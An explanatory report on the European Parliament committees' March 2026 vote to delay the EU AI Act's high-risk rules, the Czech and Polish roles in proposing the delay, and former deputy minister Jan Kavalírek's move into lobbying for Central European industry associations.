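# The European Parliament committees' March 2026 vote to delay the AI Act, and the Czech lobbying for delay

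## What is the AI Act omnibus, and what were the two committees deciding?

On 18 March 2026, the European Parliament's committees on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for a joint position on amending the EU's AI Act. They wanted to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

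The vote set out what Parliament's negotiators would ask for in talks with the governments of the member states. The full Parliament still had to approve that position, and the vote itself did not change the law. Most of the Act, including a large part of the high-risk rules, was due to start applying on 2 August 2026. *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, justifies the delay on the grounds that key technical standards might not be ready by then.

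The amending law is called the Digital Omnibus on AI, or the omnibus for short. In Brussels, an omnibus is a bill that changes several existing laws at once. As proposed, this one amended the AI Act and made minor changes to a 2018 regulation on civil aviation.

### The AI Act and its high-risk systems

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state, and it also covers providers based outside the EU that sell into it. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025, *AI Act implementation timeline*) and general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, according to their capabilities.

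The Act sorts AI systems into tiers. A few practices are illegal. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet a long list of requirements. Some other systems, including generators of synthetic images and text, have to mark their output as artificial. Almost everything else, such as a spam filter, can go on the market without special duties, apart from a general obligation on companies to see that their staff understand the AI they work with (the Act's term is "AI literacy").

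Providers do most of the work in the high-risk tier. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a plain-text copy of the regulation, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system. For example, a software company that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and an employer who runs job applications through it is a deployer.

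The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) summarises the provider's requirements as "data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight, and robustness". The software house must manage the tool's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in a way for people to oversee the results and have a quality management system. Before selling the tool, it must show that the tool meets the requirements, a step called a conformity assessment, and add the CE marking also found on toys and kettles. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents.

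A system can fall into the high-risk tier by two routes, and the omnibus gave each its own date. The first is Annex III, which lists uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice. The employment entry in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) includes AI intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which clearly covers a CV-screening tool. Similar software that sorted a company's invoices would not be high-risk. A provider whose tool does only narrow or preparatory work in a listed area can conclude that it is not high-risk, though the original Act required the provider to document that judgement and register the tool in an EU database.

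Annex I, the other route, is a list of product-safety laws. An AI system qualifies by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. The list covers medical devices. For example, if an infusion pump has an AI component that guards against dangerous doses, its manufacturer already has to comply with medical-device law, and the AI Act adds further requirements.

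Annex I has two sections, and the difference between them became a subject of negotiation. Section A contains twelve laws on products such as toys, lifts, machinery, radio equipment and medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to those products. Section B contains eight laws, nearly all on vehicles, ships, trains and aircraft. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products covered by Section B, and its requirements are meant to be introduced by amending those laws.

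### The original timetable

The AI Act was designed to take effect in stages. Article 113, as the legislators adopted it, set these at 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after entry into force. The published version, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, uses calendar dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, AI literacy, banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance, most penalties |
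| 2 August 2026 | Everything else, including the high-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | The high-risk rules for Annex I systems |

Article 113 gave the CV-screening tool until August 2026 and the medical device until August 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, is less exact and gives 2 August 2026 as the date for all the high-risk rules, as summaries of the omnibus often do.

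Under Article 111, a high-risk system that reached the market before 2 August 2026 would be subject to the Act only if its design later changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changed.

### What the Commission proposed

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the national authorities that enforce the Act, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In November 2025 the Commission was still reporting delays with these authorities and with the conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that test and certify some high-risk systems.

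Harmonised standards were missing too. These are technical standards written at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, the provider of a CV-screening tool, for example, has to decide for itself what counts as adequate robustness and be ready to defend that decision to a regulator. The Commission was also still preparing much of the official guidance that might have filled some of the gap, including its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission argued that all this risked raising compliance costs and slowing innovation.

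Its answer, on 19 November 2025, was the omnibus. The main proposals were to:

- tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with latest dates in December 2027 and August 2028;
- turn AI literacy from a duty on companies into a task for the Commission and the member states;
- extend some of the reliefs for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), such as simpler documentation, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category;
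- drop the duty to register systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk;
- let providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive personal data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias;
- give the Commission's AI Office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms;
- allow more testing in real-world conditions and in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision;
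- give AI generators already on the market an extra six months to start marking their output.

The Commission had beforehand held three consultations in the spring and summer of 2025, which drew 718 responses, and a call for evidence in September and October, which drew another 513. Niestadt reports that several business representatives responded to the call by asking for a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. The Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were "technical in nature".

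### How the EU amends such a law

The Commission proposes EU laws. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, a proposal becomes law only if the directly elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, both adopt the same text.

In Parliament, committee members first draft a report, which is in effect the Commission's text with the changes they want, and vote on it. The full Parliament, meeting in plenary, then decides whether to adopt the result as its negotiating mandate. The Council agrees its own mandate. Negotiators for the two institutions then meet the Commission in trilogues, which are closed talks aimed at a single compromise text. Their agreement is provisional until Parliament and the Council have each voted for it.

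The Council agreed its mandate for the omnibus on 13 March 2026, five days before the committees voted. It had already replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with fixed dates, and *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes the committees' report as aligned with the Council on that point. So by 18 March the two institutions no longer disagreed about the length of the delay, and their talks would mostly concern other things.

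The plenary gave its mandate on 26 March and the trilogue produced a deal on 7 May, according to the later web version of Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. The Council followed on 29 June, according to the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026).

The omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication. According to dates from European Sources Online, the AI Act itself took more than three years to go through the same stages, from April 2021 to July 2024, including half a year between the Council's position and Parliament's and another half-year before a deal.

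### Two committees, two rapporteurs

Parliament usually puts one committee in charge of a bill, but two, IMCO and LIBE, shared the AI Act, and the law amending it went to the same pair. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) includes their joint report on the Act. IMCO deals with the single market, product rules and consumer protection, while LIBE deals with data protection, policing, borders and fundamental rights. The Act covers subjects from both lists, such as AI-equipped medical devices for IMCO and police profiling tools for LIBE. Its legal basis is the treaty article on the single market and, for certain police uses of biometrics, also the article on data protection.

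The two committees deliberated jointly under Rule 59 of Parliament's rules of procedure, and the 118 votes on 18 March are their combined total. Three other committees (transport and tourism, culture and education, and legal affairs) gave opinions, according to Parliament's final resolution (European Parliament, 2026).

A rapporteur is the member who drafts a committee's report, seeks a majority for it and later leads Parliament's negotiations in the trilogues. The two committees each had a co-rapporteur: Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), for IMCO, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe, for LIBE. McNamara co-chaired Parliament's working group on putting the AI Act into practice, and Kokalari had worked on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew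 Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026).

Kokalari was a shadow rapporteur on that earlier law. Each political group that does not hold the rapporteurship appoints a shadow to follow the file and negotiate for it. Rapporteurs need the shadows' support because no group has a majority alone. Members propose amendments, often hundreds that contradict one another, and the rapporteurs and shadows try to merge them into compromise amendments that enough groups will support. Much of the negotiation is over before the committee votes.

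The three centrist groups, the EPP, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and Renew, together hold a majority of Parliament's seats. The EPP and Renew provided the co-rapporteurs, so the S&D had to work through its shadow rapporteurs. McNamara said after the vote that the compromise was acceptable to "the majority of the Parliament and at least the centrist parties".

### The deadline

The deadline for everyone involved was 2 August 2026, when the high-risk requirements were due to start applying. The original dates stood until an amending law was in force, and no committee vote, mandate or trilogue deal could suspend them. If the talks had continued past the summer, the provider of a new CV-screening tool would have had to meet the requirements from 2 August, whether or not there were standards to follow.

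Before the committees voted, *Projects & Resources*, from the trade association European Outdoor Group, described the planned timetable as trilogues in March and April, a final plenary vote in June, and entry into force on 1 August, one day before the deadline. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. With the twenty days the AI Act had allowed, it would have taken effect on 13 August, eleven days after the deadline.

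## What did the Czech government ask for in 2025, and was it the first to ask?

The Czech government asked on 6 June 2025 for a two-year delay to the parts of the AI Act that did not yet apply. Jan Kavalírek made the request for the government at a meeting of telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg, more than five months before the Commission proposed the omnibus. He has since presented that day as the beginning of the postponement. "We were the country that proposed this postponement," he said in a May 2026 article from the Czech news site Lupa.cz, which the Czech Technical University in Prague reprinted (CTU, 2026).

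He did make the request, and he is the first minister known to have specified two years. But Poland had raised the idea of a postponement in writing with the same ministers four days earlier, and its representative argued for it at the same meeting.

### The request in Luxembourg

Kavalírek was deputy minister of industry and trade at the time. heise's *AI Regulation*, a German news report on the meeting, also describes him as the country's AI commissioner. He was the first to hold that post, according to *Jan Kavalírek strengthens CRA team, will cover AI Gigafactory project coordination*, an announcement by České Radiokomunikace, which later hired him. The government seems to have appointed him on 28 May, nine days before the meeting, when it approved its plan for implementing the AI Act. i-star.cz's *Evropský akt o umělé inteligenci a Česká republika*, a Czech briefing from August 2025,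 links to a notice from the Czech AI association that apparently announces both.

He told the ministers that the Act was large and complicated and that meeting it "requires more time, especially for private stakeholders". Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* quotes those words but dates the meeting to 5 June, when the transport ministers met. The case for delay also rested on the missing standards. *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, Sedlák's June 2026 article for Lupa.cz, quotes Kavalírek later making this point more broadly, about the risk of fines for breaking requirements that nobody was ready for and that lacked the necessary infrastructure.

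The Czech government sent its request to the Commission because the ministers could not have moved the dates by themselves. According to heise, Kavalírek asked the Commission to consider amending parts of the Act through the omnibus, which was planned but had no date yet. The government therefore wanted the Commission to consider simplifying the Act as well as postponing it.

There seems to have been no Czech document. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2025) list the papers that governments tabled for the telecommunications ministers that Friday. The Czech Republic and ten other states signed one of them, on the jamming of satellite navigation. The AI Act came up under "any other business", in an item on simplifying digital law, and the only paper attached was a note from Poland. The Council "took note" of it, the usual wording when ministers hear something without making a decision.

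The minutes do not record what each minister said under that item, so the evidence for the Czech request comes from reporters. It is good evidence, because Andrews, heise and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, all report that Prague asked for a two-year delay. Kavalírek made the request in a statement during a debate. Sedlák makes it sound more formal by writing that he "submitted" a proposal to the Council and then gradually won over other states.

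The reports differ on how much of the Act he wanted to postpone. Andrews has him asking for all the parts not yet in place, and heise for some of them. On the broader reading, the dates would have moved like this:

| Rules | Original date | Two years later | Latest date in the Commission's November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, national authorities | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change |
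| High-risk rules for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |

The provider of a CV-screening tool would have had until August 2028, eight months longer than the Commission eventually proposed. Providers of large language models would also have gained two years, whereas the November proposal did not delay their main obligations. Member states would have had two more years to name the authorities that enforce the Act.

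### How the other governments reacted

No other minister endorses the two-year delay in these reports, but Germany's came closest. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said his country was "very open" to reviewing an extension of the deadlines because standards were missing, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). His position was narrower than the Czech one. If the standards are the only problem, the delay needs to last only until companies have had time to use them, but Kavalírek also cited the scale of the Act, which standards would not change.

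The Danish minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, wanted much more than a delay. According to heise, she called for a halt to all new digital rules and a reform of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Spanish minister, Óscar López, was the sceptic. He supported simplification but did not want it to become deregulation. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said, as Andrews reports. He also pointed out that the Act already had tools, such as sandboxes, to help companies comply.

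Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, made a small concession to Prague, saying that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...". She did not commit to a date or length for any postponement. She also complained that the discussion was making companies less willing to engage with the Act because they thought it might be delayed.

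### Poland's note

Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025. The presidency chairs most ministerial meetings and strongly influences what they discuss. Poland made simplifying digital rules one of its priorities. In March it organised a debate among national officials about the overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR, and on 10 April it held a round table with industry associations, including BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU.

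It wrote up the results in a note for the ministers, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), dated 2 June. Most of the note is a table of problems and possible remedies. One suggestion is to reuse the "stop-the-clock" mechanism for technology laws. The EU had used it earlier that year to postpone some of its corporate sustainability rules. Under the suggestion, a technology law's application would be postponed "if compliance tools like standards are not available". The two examples given are the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products.

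This proposes, or at least suggests, postponing the AI Act, and it was in the ministers' papers before Kavalírek spoke. Whose proposal it was is debatable, because the note presents its ideas as ones that stakeholder groups had raised repeatedly, and offers them "for further analysis". A Czech official could fairly say that Poland was passing on what industry had told it, and that the Czech government was the first to ask for a delay in its own name.

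Other evidence from that week weakens that defence and shows that, by the time of the meeting, Poland was doing more than forwarding a list. On 3 June, Bertuzzi's *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (2025) reported the note as a Polish proposal and added that the Commission was already considering a stop-the-clock. On or around the morning of the meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that Poland would "formally propose" one that day. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts* reported that Dariusz Standerski, the Polish secretary of state for digital affairs, promoted the mechanism for parts of the AI Act in the public session.

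The American statement is the weakest of these because it is a prediction by a lobby that supported the delay. But it shows that people following the file in Brussels expected the proposal to come from Warsaw.

The Czech claim to have been first is true in a narrow sense. The Czech government seems to have been the first to ask for a specific length of delay, and it asked for more than Poland did. It wanted a flat two years, whereas Poland's idea was to delay if the standards were missing. The Commission's November proposal looked more like the Polish idea, because it tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, though it also set a latest start date.

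In *Průmysl a výzkum střední a východní Evropy vysílá do Bruselu společný hlas* (2026), a January press release from the Czech Confederation of Industry (SPČR) announcing his new job in Brussels, Kavalírek also made the wider claim that the Czech Republic had been the first in the EU to propose removing unnecessary bureaucracy from the AI Act, and that it had won support for this. The Polish note casts doubt on this claim too, because it contains several ideas for lightening the Act, such as exemptions for small companies, faster assessments for simple high-risk systems and shared compliance services.

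The i-star.cz briefing probably misdates the Czech request of June 2025. It describes the Czech presidency of 2022 pushing for a narrower definition of AI and a shorter list of high-risk systems, then a later Czech proposal for a two-year delay, which the other states rejected, and then the Act entering into force without a delay. That order would put the proposal before August 2024, but its length and reasoning match the June 2025 request. The briefing's statement that other states rejected the request does not fit the meeting either, as the ministers never voted on it.

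People complained about the timetable before either government acted. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the original trilogues that the deadlines were too short. The law was still under negotiation then, so this was not a request to postpone one already in force.

### The calls for delay that summer

Companies and their associations were also asking for more time. On 5 June, the day before the ministers met, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, told the Commission that the August 2025 deadline for general-purpose models was too close because a voluntary code of practice and other guidance were still missing. The rules for those models are separate from the high-risk rules that the omnibus later postponed. Helzer and Torres wanted the whole Act delayed. They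 cited initial costs of €300,000 to €400,000 for a small company developing high-risk systems, and spent much of their statement attacking the Act's requirements.

In a letter dated 27 June, *Urgent Concerns* (2025), the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic first supported the Act's objectives, then turned to how the standards were being developed. Three days later, the confederation announced that it had signed a joint statement to the Commission and its AI Office with 20 other European business associations and startups. In that announcement, *European Industry Calls for More Practical AI Standards* (2025), it complained that the standards were becoming too prescriptive and fragmented, with small companies bearing most of the burden.

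This makes the letter a poor example of Czech pressure for a postponement. The government argued that companies needed more time until the standards arrived, while the confederation worried about what the standards would contain. The two concerns are compatible. The confederation was also among the organisations that engaged Kavalírek after he left office.

In early July more than 40 chief executives of large European companies, including the heads of Mercedes-Benz and the French AI company Mistral, sent the Commission an open letter asking for a two-year pause. Kavalírek had named the same period a month earlier. Nothing in the public accounts connects the two requests. The executives may have taken the number from him, but two years is also an obvious length to ask for.

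The US government was also pressing the Commission. Bertuzzi's report on the June meeting gives "mounting pressure" from Washington and the late standards as the background to the ministers' debate. When the Commission published its proposal in November, the Polish broadcaster TVP Info reported that the Trump administration and the largest technology companies had played a substantial part in it.

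The member states were slow to agree. Denmark took over the Council presidency in July, and in a note of 23 September it asked the other governments whether the late standards could justify a "pause". They were still split, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. The ministers had only taken note in June, and the Council did not adopt its formal position on the omnibus until March 2026. These dates are hard to reconcile with České Radiokomunikace's announcement that Kavalírek pushed the Czech proposal through the Council until the Commission adopted it.

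By the time the Commission published its proposal on 19 November, more governments supported a delay. TVP Info lists Poland, Sweden, Denmark and the Czech Republic as having sought a postponement earlier, and Germany and France as having joined them just before publication. TVP Info is a Polish broadcaster, which may explain why it names Poland first, but its list does show that by November outsiders saw the Czech government as one of several behind the idea.

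### How ready was the Czech state?

In June the Czech Republic could present itself as asking for more time on behalf of other countries. According to heise, it was further along than Germany in the legal work the Act requires of member states. Each country has to decide who will supervise companies and give those authorities the powers and money to do it.

The plan of 28 May had settled the first part. ÚNMZ's *Vláda schválila klíčový dokument pro rozvoj i bezpečnost AI v Česku* (2025), a press release from the Czech office for standards and metrology, describes how the work would be divided. The Ministry of Industry and Trade would coordinate and draft a national AI law. The Czech Telecommunication Office would supervise the market. ÚNMZ would approve and monitor the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems, and the Czech Standardization Agency would run the regulatory sandbox.

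*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025), a survey of the national authorities, reports that some member states had still not formally designated these authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. According to the i-star.cz briefing, the Czech Republic met the deadline because the government had named the main bodies in its May plan. But the briefing also lists the country among about ten that had only partial drafts or a provisional choice of authority in mid-2025.

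Both descriptions can be true, because the Czech cabinet had named an office but no law allowed that office to inspect companies and fine them. Kavalírek's team prepared the bill while he was at the ministry, according to České Radiokomunikace, and the consultation on it ended in October 2025. Andrej Babiš's cabinet then inherited the bill from Petr Fiala's, and the government's legislative council did not discuss it until August 2026.

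The bill was due before the cabinet on 9 November 2026, more than fifteen months after the EU deadline and over seventeen months after the plan. Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026), published the day before, reports that the telecommunication office would need at least 24 posts in three new departments, and that the law would cost more than 207 million crowns between 2026 and 2028. The central bank would supervise AI in banks and insurers, and the data protection office would also do some of the work. The article gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, but the omnibus had by then delayed them.

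The data protection office disputed its role and said that it would not receive enough money for its new tasks. The national cybersecurity agency disagreed with the ministry about which questions the agency should have to give opinions on. In 2025 Karel Havlíček, then in opposition, doubted that the telecommunication office had the capacity to supervise AI and suggested that the ministry do it instead. He is now the minister, and his ministry's bill gives the job to the telecommunication office.

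The Czech request may still have been sincere, since a government that cannot get its own supervisors in place on time has some reason to believe that companies are struggling too. But the delay makes it harder to see the Czech Republic as a well-prepared country speaking for the others. On the broader reading of Kavalírek's request, the government was also asking for two more years to get its own supervisors in place. It did not get them, because the Commission left the deadline for national authorities unchanged. The ministry warns in its explanatory report on the bill that the Commission could open infringement proceedings against the Czech Republic, so it wants the law to take effect on the fifteenth day after publication.

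## Who engaged Jan Kavalírek to lobby in Brussels in 2026, and for what?

Four associations, three of them Czech, announced in Prague on 8 January 2026 that they had appointed Jan Kavalírek to represent them on AI in Brussels. The committees voted just under ten weeks later. The associations called his post ambassador for artificial intelligence and emerging technologies for Central and Eastern Europe, and wanted him to press for less bureaucracy in AI regulation. They did not announce who would pay him or how much.

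The title can mislead. No government gave him this post, and an ambassador in this sense is a lobbyist and spokesman for private associations.

### The bodies behind the post

SPČR's press release includes the associations' descriptions of themselves:

| Body | Whom it brings together | Membership of a European federation |
|---|---|---|
| Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic | Industrial, technology and exporting companies; it is the largest Czech employers' organisation | BusinessEurope |
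| Czech National AI Platform (CNAIP) | Representatives of industry, research, universities and public administration | None given |
| Association for Applied Research in IT (AAVIT) | Technology companies, research organisations and individual experts | DIGITALEUROPE |
| AI Chamber | Businesses, non-profits, experts and policymakers in the CEE region, with a focus on smaller companies | None given |

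A fifth body, the CEE Digital Coalition, supported the appointment but was not one of the organisations that made it. The release lists the coalition, BusinessEurope and DIGITALEUROPE as European platforms with which Kavalírek would work closely.

The four associations presented Kavalírek's appointment as the region's first coordinated mandate on AI, but only one of them, AI Chamber, was from outside the Czech Republic. No national employers' federation from Poland, Hungary or any other country in the region took part. CNAIP is an unusual sponsor for a lobbyist because some of the people it brings together work for the state.

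### The mandate

According to the English version of the announcement, *Industry and Research in Central and Eastern Europe Speak with One Voice*, Kavalírek was to represent the four organisations "primarily towards European Union institutions" and help coordinate the region's position on new digital laws, including the AI Act, the Data Act (the EU's law on sharing data, such as data that connected products generate) and the omnibus packages. He was to argue for positions that the partners had jointly approved.

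The announcement also calls the role "expert-led, coordinating, and non-political". Lobbying legislators to change a law is political in the ordinary sense of the word, especially when their groups disagree about it, though "non-political" is fair if it means that he did not work for a party. Kavalírek described his priorities as cutting bureaucracy and making the region and the EU more competitive. Many people in Brussels share those aims, but others see that "bureaucracy" as protection for the people on whom companies use AI.

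### Does a small region need its own lobbyist?

Kavalírek argued that the post was needed because the region had strong industry and good experts but had long lacked a systematic voice in Brussels. Tomasz Snażyk, the head of AI Chamber, said the region's associations had to agree on their positions to prevent policies that would discourage small companies and startups from developing their own AI. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic has since argued, in *Czech Confederation of Industry strengthens CEE+ business coordination* (2026), that businesses in the region have to set their priorities together and early, rather than only react to each proposal at national level.

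About 50,000 people work for lobby groups in Brussels, according to the Czech justice ministry's annual report on lobbying, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti Ministerstva spravedlnosti na úseku regulace lobbování* (2026). Around two thirds of registered lobbying organisations spend less than €100,000 a year, which would not pay for much of a presence there. A software company with 30 employees in Brno cannot send someone to follow a bill through Parliament, and a national association may struggle to do it for every bill that matters to its members. Four associations can do it more cheaply by sharing one person.

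Czech industry could already lobby in Brussels through the confederation and BusinessEurope, and the new post gave it a second channel with a regional label. Sedlák, in *Český hlas proti bruselské byrokracii sílí*, counts the Czech Republic, acting through these two bodies, among the most active forces for deregulation in the EU. BusinessEurope campaigns for the digital omnibus package, and the confederation's president, Jan Rafaj, will become one of BusinessEurope's ten vice-presidents in January 2027.

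Together, the four bodies also spoke mainly for organisations that develop, sell or use AI. Milena Jabůrková, the confederation's vice-president, said that officials and members of Parliament should listen to those with "skin in the game", by which she meant companies, researchers and academics. Job applicants whom CV-screening tools may reject also have something at stake, but none of the four bodies exists to represent them.

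### Who paid?

None of the three published versions of the announcement, including AAVIT's *CEE Industry and Research Unite on AI* (2026), contains a sum or explains how the partners would share the costs. They also do not specify whether Kavalírek was an employee or a contractor.

The confederation seems to have been at least his administrative home. His contact address for journalists was there, and the Lupa.cz article that CTU reprinted describes him as falling under the confederation "and other organizations". Neither detail proves that the confederation paid him.

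In June 2026 Sedlák linked to an earlier Lupa.cz article about the appointment. According to the article's web address, a former government commissioner is returning to lobbying and will also defend the interests of giants such as Google, Nvidia and Apple. This does not show that any of the three hired him or funded the post. A lobbyist for an association speaks for its members, so it is more likely that these companies belong to one of the four bodies, or to a federation above them. The announcement does not name individual member companies.

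The question matters because the associations talked mostly about the region, its startups and its smaller companies. MEPs were also asking who was behind the omnibus. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that at the hearing on 26 January, less than three weeks after the appointment, MEPs raised the possible influence of lobbying by large US technology companies.

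The confederation's entry in the EU's Transparency Register would not show what it spent on one ambassador, because the register gives only a broad range for each organisation's total spending on EU lobbying. The register is a public database of lobbying organisations, run jointly by Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

### What he did before the March vote

Little published evidence shows what Kavalírek did between January and the vote, and the best of it is about the confederation rather than him.

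Members of the European Parliament publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists, and the independent website MP of the Week copies these lists from Parliament's records. The most relevant entry is on its page *Markéta GREGOROVÁ* (2026). Gregorová, a Czech member, was the Greens' shadow rapporteur on the omnibus. On 3 March, fifteen days before the vote, she met the confederation and listed the meeting as an "AI omnibus meeting".

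Kavalírek may well have attended the meeting, since his job was to represent the confederation to members of Parliament on AI. But the entry gives only the organisation's name, and the confederation could have sent someone else. The confederation met Gregorová again on 24 March, about cyber threats in 3D printing.

Before the vote, she also declared meetings on the AI omnibus with three organisations besides the confederation: the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe.

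The other entries are weaker evidence. According to MP of the Week's *Tomáš ZDECHOVSKÝ* (2026), Zdechovský, a Czech EPP member who sits on both IMCO and LIBE, met representatives of "Industry and trade union - Czech Republic" on 28 January. This could be a loose translation of the confederation's Czech name. But he gave no subject for the meeting and listed fourteen others that day, several with defence companies and associations, so there is no particular reason to think this one was about AI.

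Jaroslav Bžoch, another Czech shadow rapporteur on the omnibus, met the confederation about the priorities of Czech businesses, but that was in January 2025, almost a year before Kavalírek's post existed (MP of the Week, *Jaroslav BŽOCH*).

Even complete members' lists would leave a lot out, because they cover only Parliament. The Council was working on its own position until 13 March, so a lobbyist who cared about the dates had good reason to talk to national officials as well.

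His requests are just as hard to establish. The associations had promised jointly approved positions, but their announcement contains none on the omnibus. It gives no preferred dates for the high-risk rules and makes no request about how the Act should treat products such as machinery or medical devices. In January Kavalírek called in general terms for less unnecessary bureaucracy and more investment in research. By then the Commission had proposed the kind of delay he had sought as deputy minister.

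Two of his sponsors, the confederation and AI Chamber, later took part in a detailed joint position. In September 2026, they hosted a round table in Prague for business organisations from the region, which also sent a joint letter to the member states about the other digital omnibus, a separate bill on data protection, cybersecurity and related rules. The confederation highlighted five areas, including a clear legal basis under the GDPR for developing AI and a single procedure for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The letter came about six weeks after the AI omnibus had taken effect, and the confederation's account of it does not mention Kavalírek.

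### From the ministry to the associations

As deputy minister, Kavalírek proposed postponing the AI Act at a Council meeting in June 2025. Seven months later he represented industry on the same law. České Radiokomunikace writes that the associations appointed him "upon leaving the ministry", so he apparently took no long break between the two roles.

People who object to such moves mainly worry that a former official will take contacts and knowledge of governments' negotiating positions to an employer who benefits from them, and that an official who hopes for a job in industry may start to favour industry while still in office. Kavalírek had useful knowledge, and the associations introduced him by his former titles. There is no evidence that he shaped Czech policy to suit a future employer.

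In his defence, Kavalírek wanted a lighter AI Act while he was in government as well as afterwards, and he said in January that he meant to build on his earlier work. The associations also announced his appointment at a press conference, which was more open than a quiet consultancy contract would have been. But his consistency is only partly reassuring, because if a deputy minister can go on to make the same case for an industry lobby, the government's position was probably close to industry's to begin with.

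The rules did little to restrain Kavalírek's move into lobbying. The Czech lobbying act, No. 168/2025, took effect on 1 July 2025, while he was in office. It requires lobbyists to register, tell the people they approach whom they represent, and file public declarations of their contacts. Officials and politicians must include a record of lobbying, which the act calls a legislative footprint, in the documents that accompany a bill. By the end of 2025 the register listed 551 lobbyists.

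But the Czech lobbying act does not cover lobbying on EU legislation, as the Ministry of Justice points out, so it does not cover most of what the associations engaged Kavalírek to do. It may not even cover a conversation with a Czech minister about how to vote in the Council. It would presumably apply if he lobbied on the Czech bill that his own team had drafted to implement the AI Act.

Lobbying in Brussels is covered by the Transparency Register, whose principle the justice ministry sums up as no registration, no meeting. MP of the Week marks the confederation as registered. The principle is applied more loosely in practice. Only 56% of Gregorová's declared meetings and 9% of Zdechovský's were with a registered organisation. Many of the others were with embassies, public authorities or individuals, who do not normally need to register, but some were with companies and associations.

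Registration requires disclosure, though, and does not stop anyone from changing jobs. The EU's cooling-off rules apply to people who leave EU institutions, such as former commissioners, but Kavalírek had worked for a national government. Czech conflict-of-interest law restricts some former officials for a year, mainly those who decided on large public contracts and want to join a company that gained from them. Joining a trade association that wants a law changed does not fit that description.

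### The gigafactory

By June 2026, Kavalírek was also working for České Radiokomunikace (CRA), a Czech telecommunications company that operates eight data centres. CRA created the position of Director for EU AI Affairs for him, and he kept the ambassador's post.

He coordinates CRA's bid for an AI gigafactory, one of the very large computing centres for training AI models that the EU plans to support. CRA is building a data centre on the edge of Prague that could become part of the project, with up to 77 megawatts of power and computing capacity equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

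CRA says that while Kavalírek was at the ministry, he initiated the Czech application and the company applied with the ministry's official support. He now works for CRA, where his duties include dealing with the Czech state and the European Commission about the same project, which was also due to go before the Czech government.

CRA presents this history as his main qualification. Its chief executive, Miloš Mastník, said that Kavalírek had known the project "from its inception". Few people probably know the bid better, and if it succeeds, the Czech Republic gains as well as CRA. But a cooling-off period is meant to keep an official's knowledge of an application from the applicant. A rival company that had wanted the ministry's support would have reason to complain.

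This job has less to do with the AI Act delay, because CRA rents out computing capacity and had no obvious direct stake in when the rules for CV-screening tools or medical devices would start to apply.

### Lukáš Kačena

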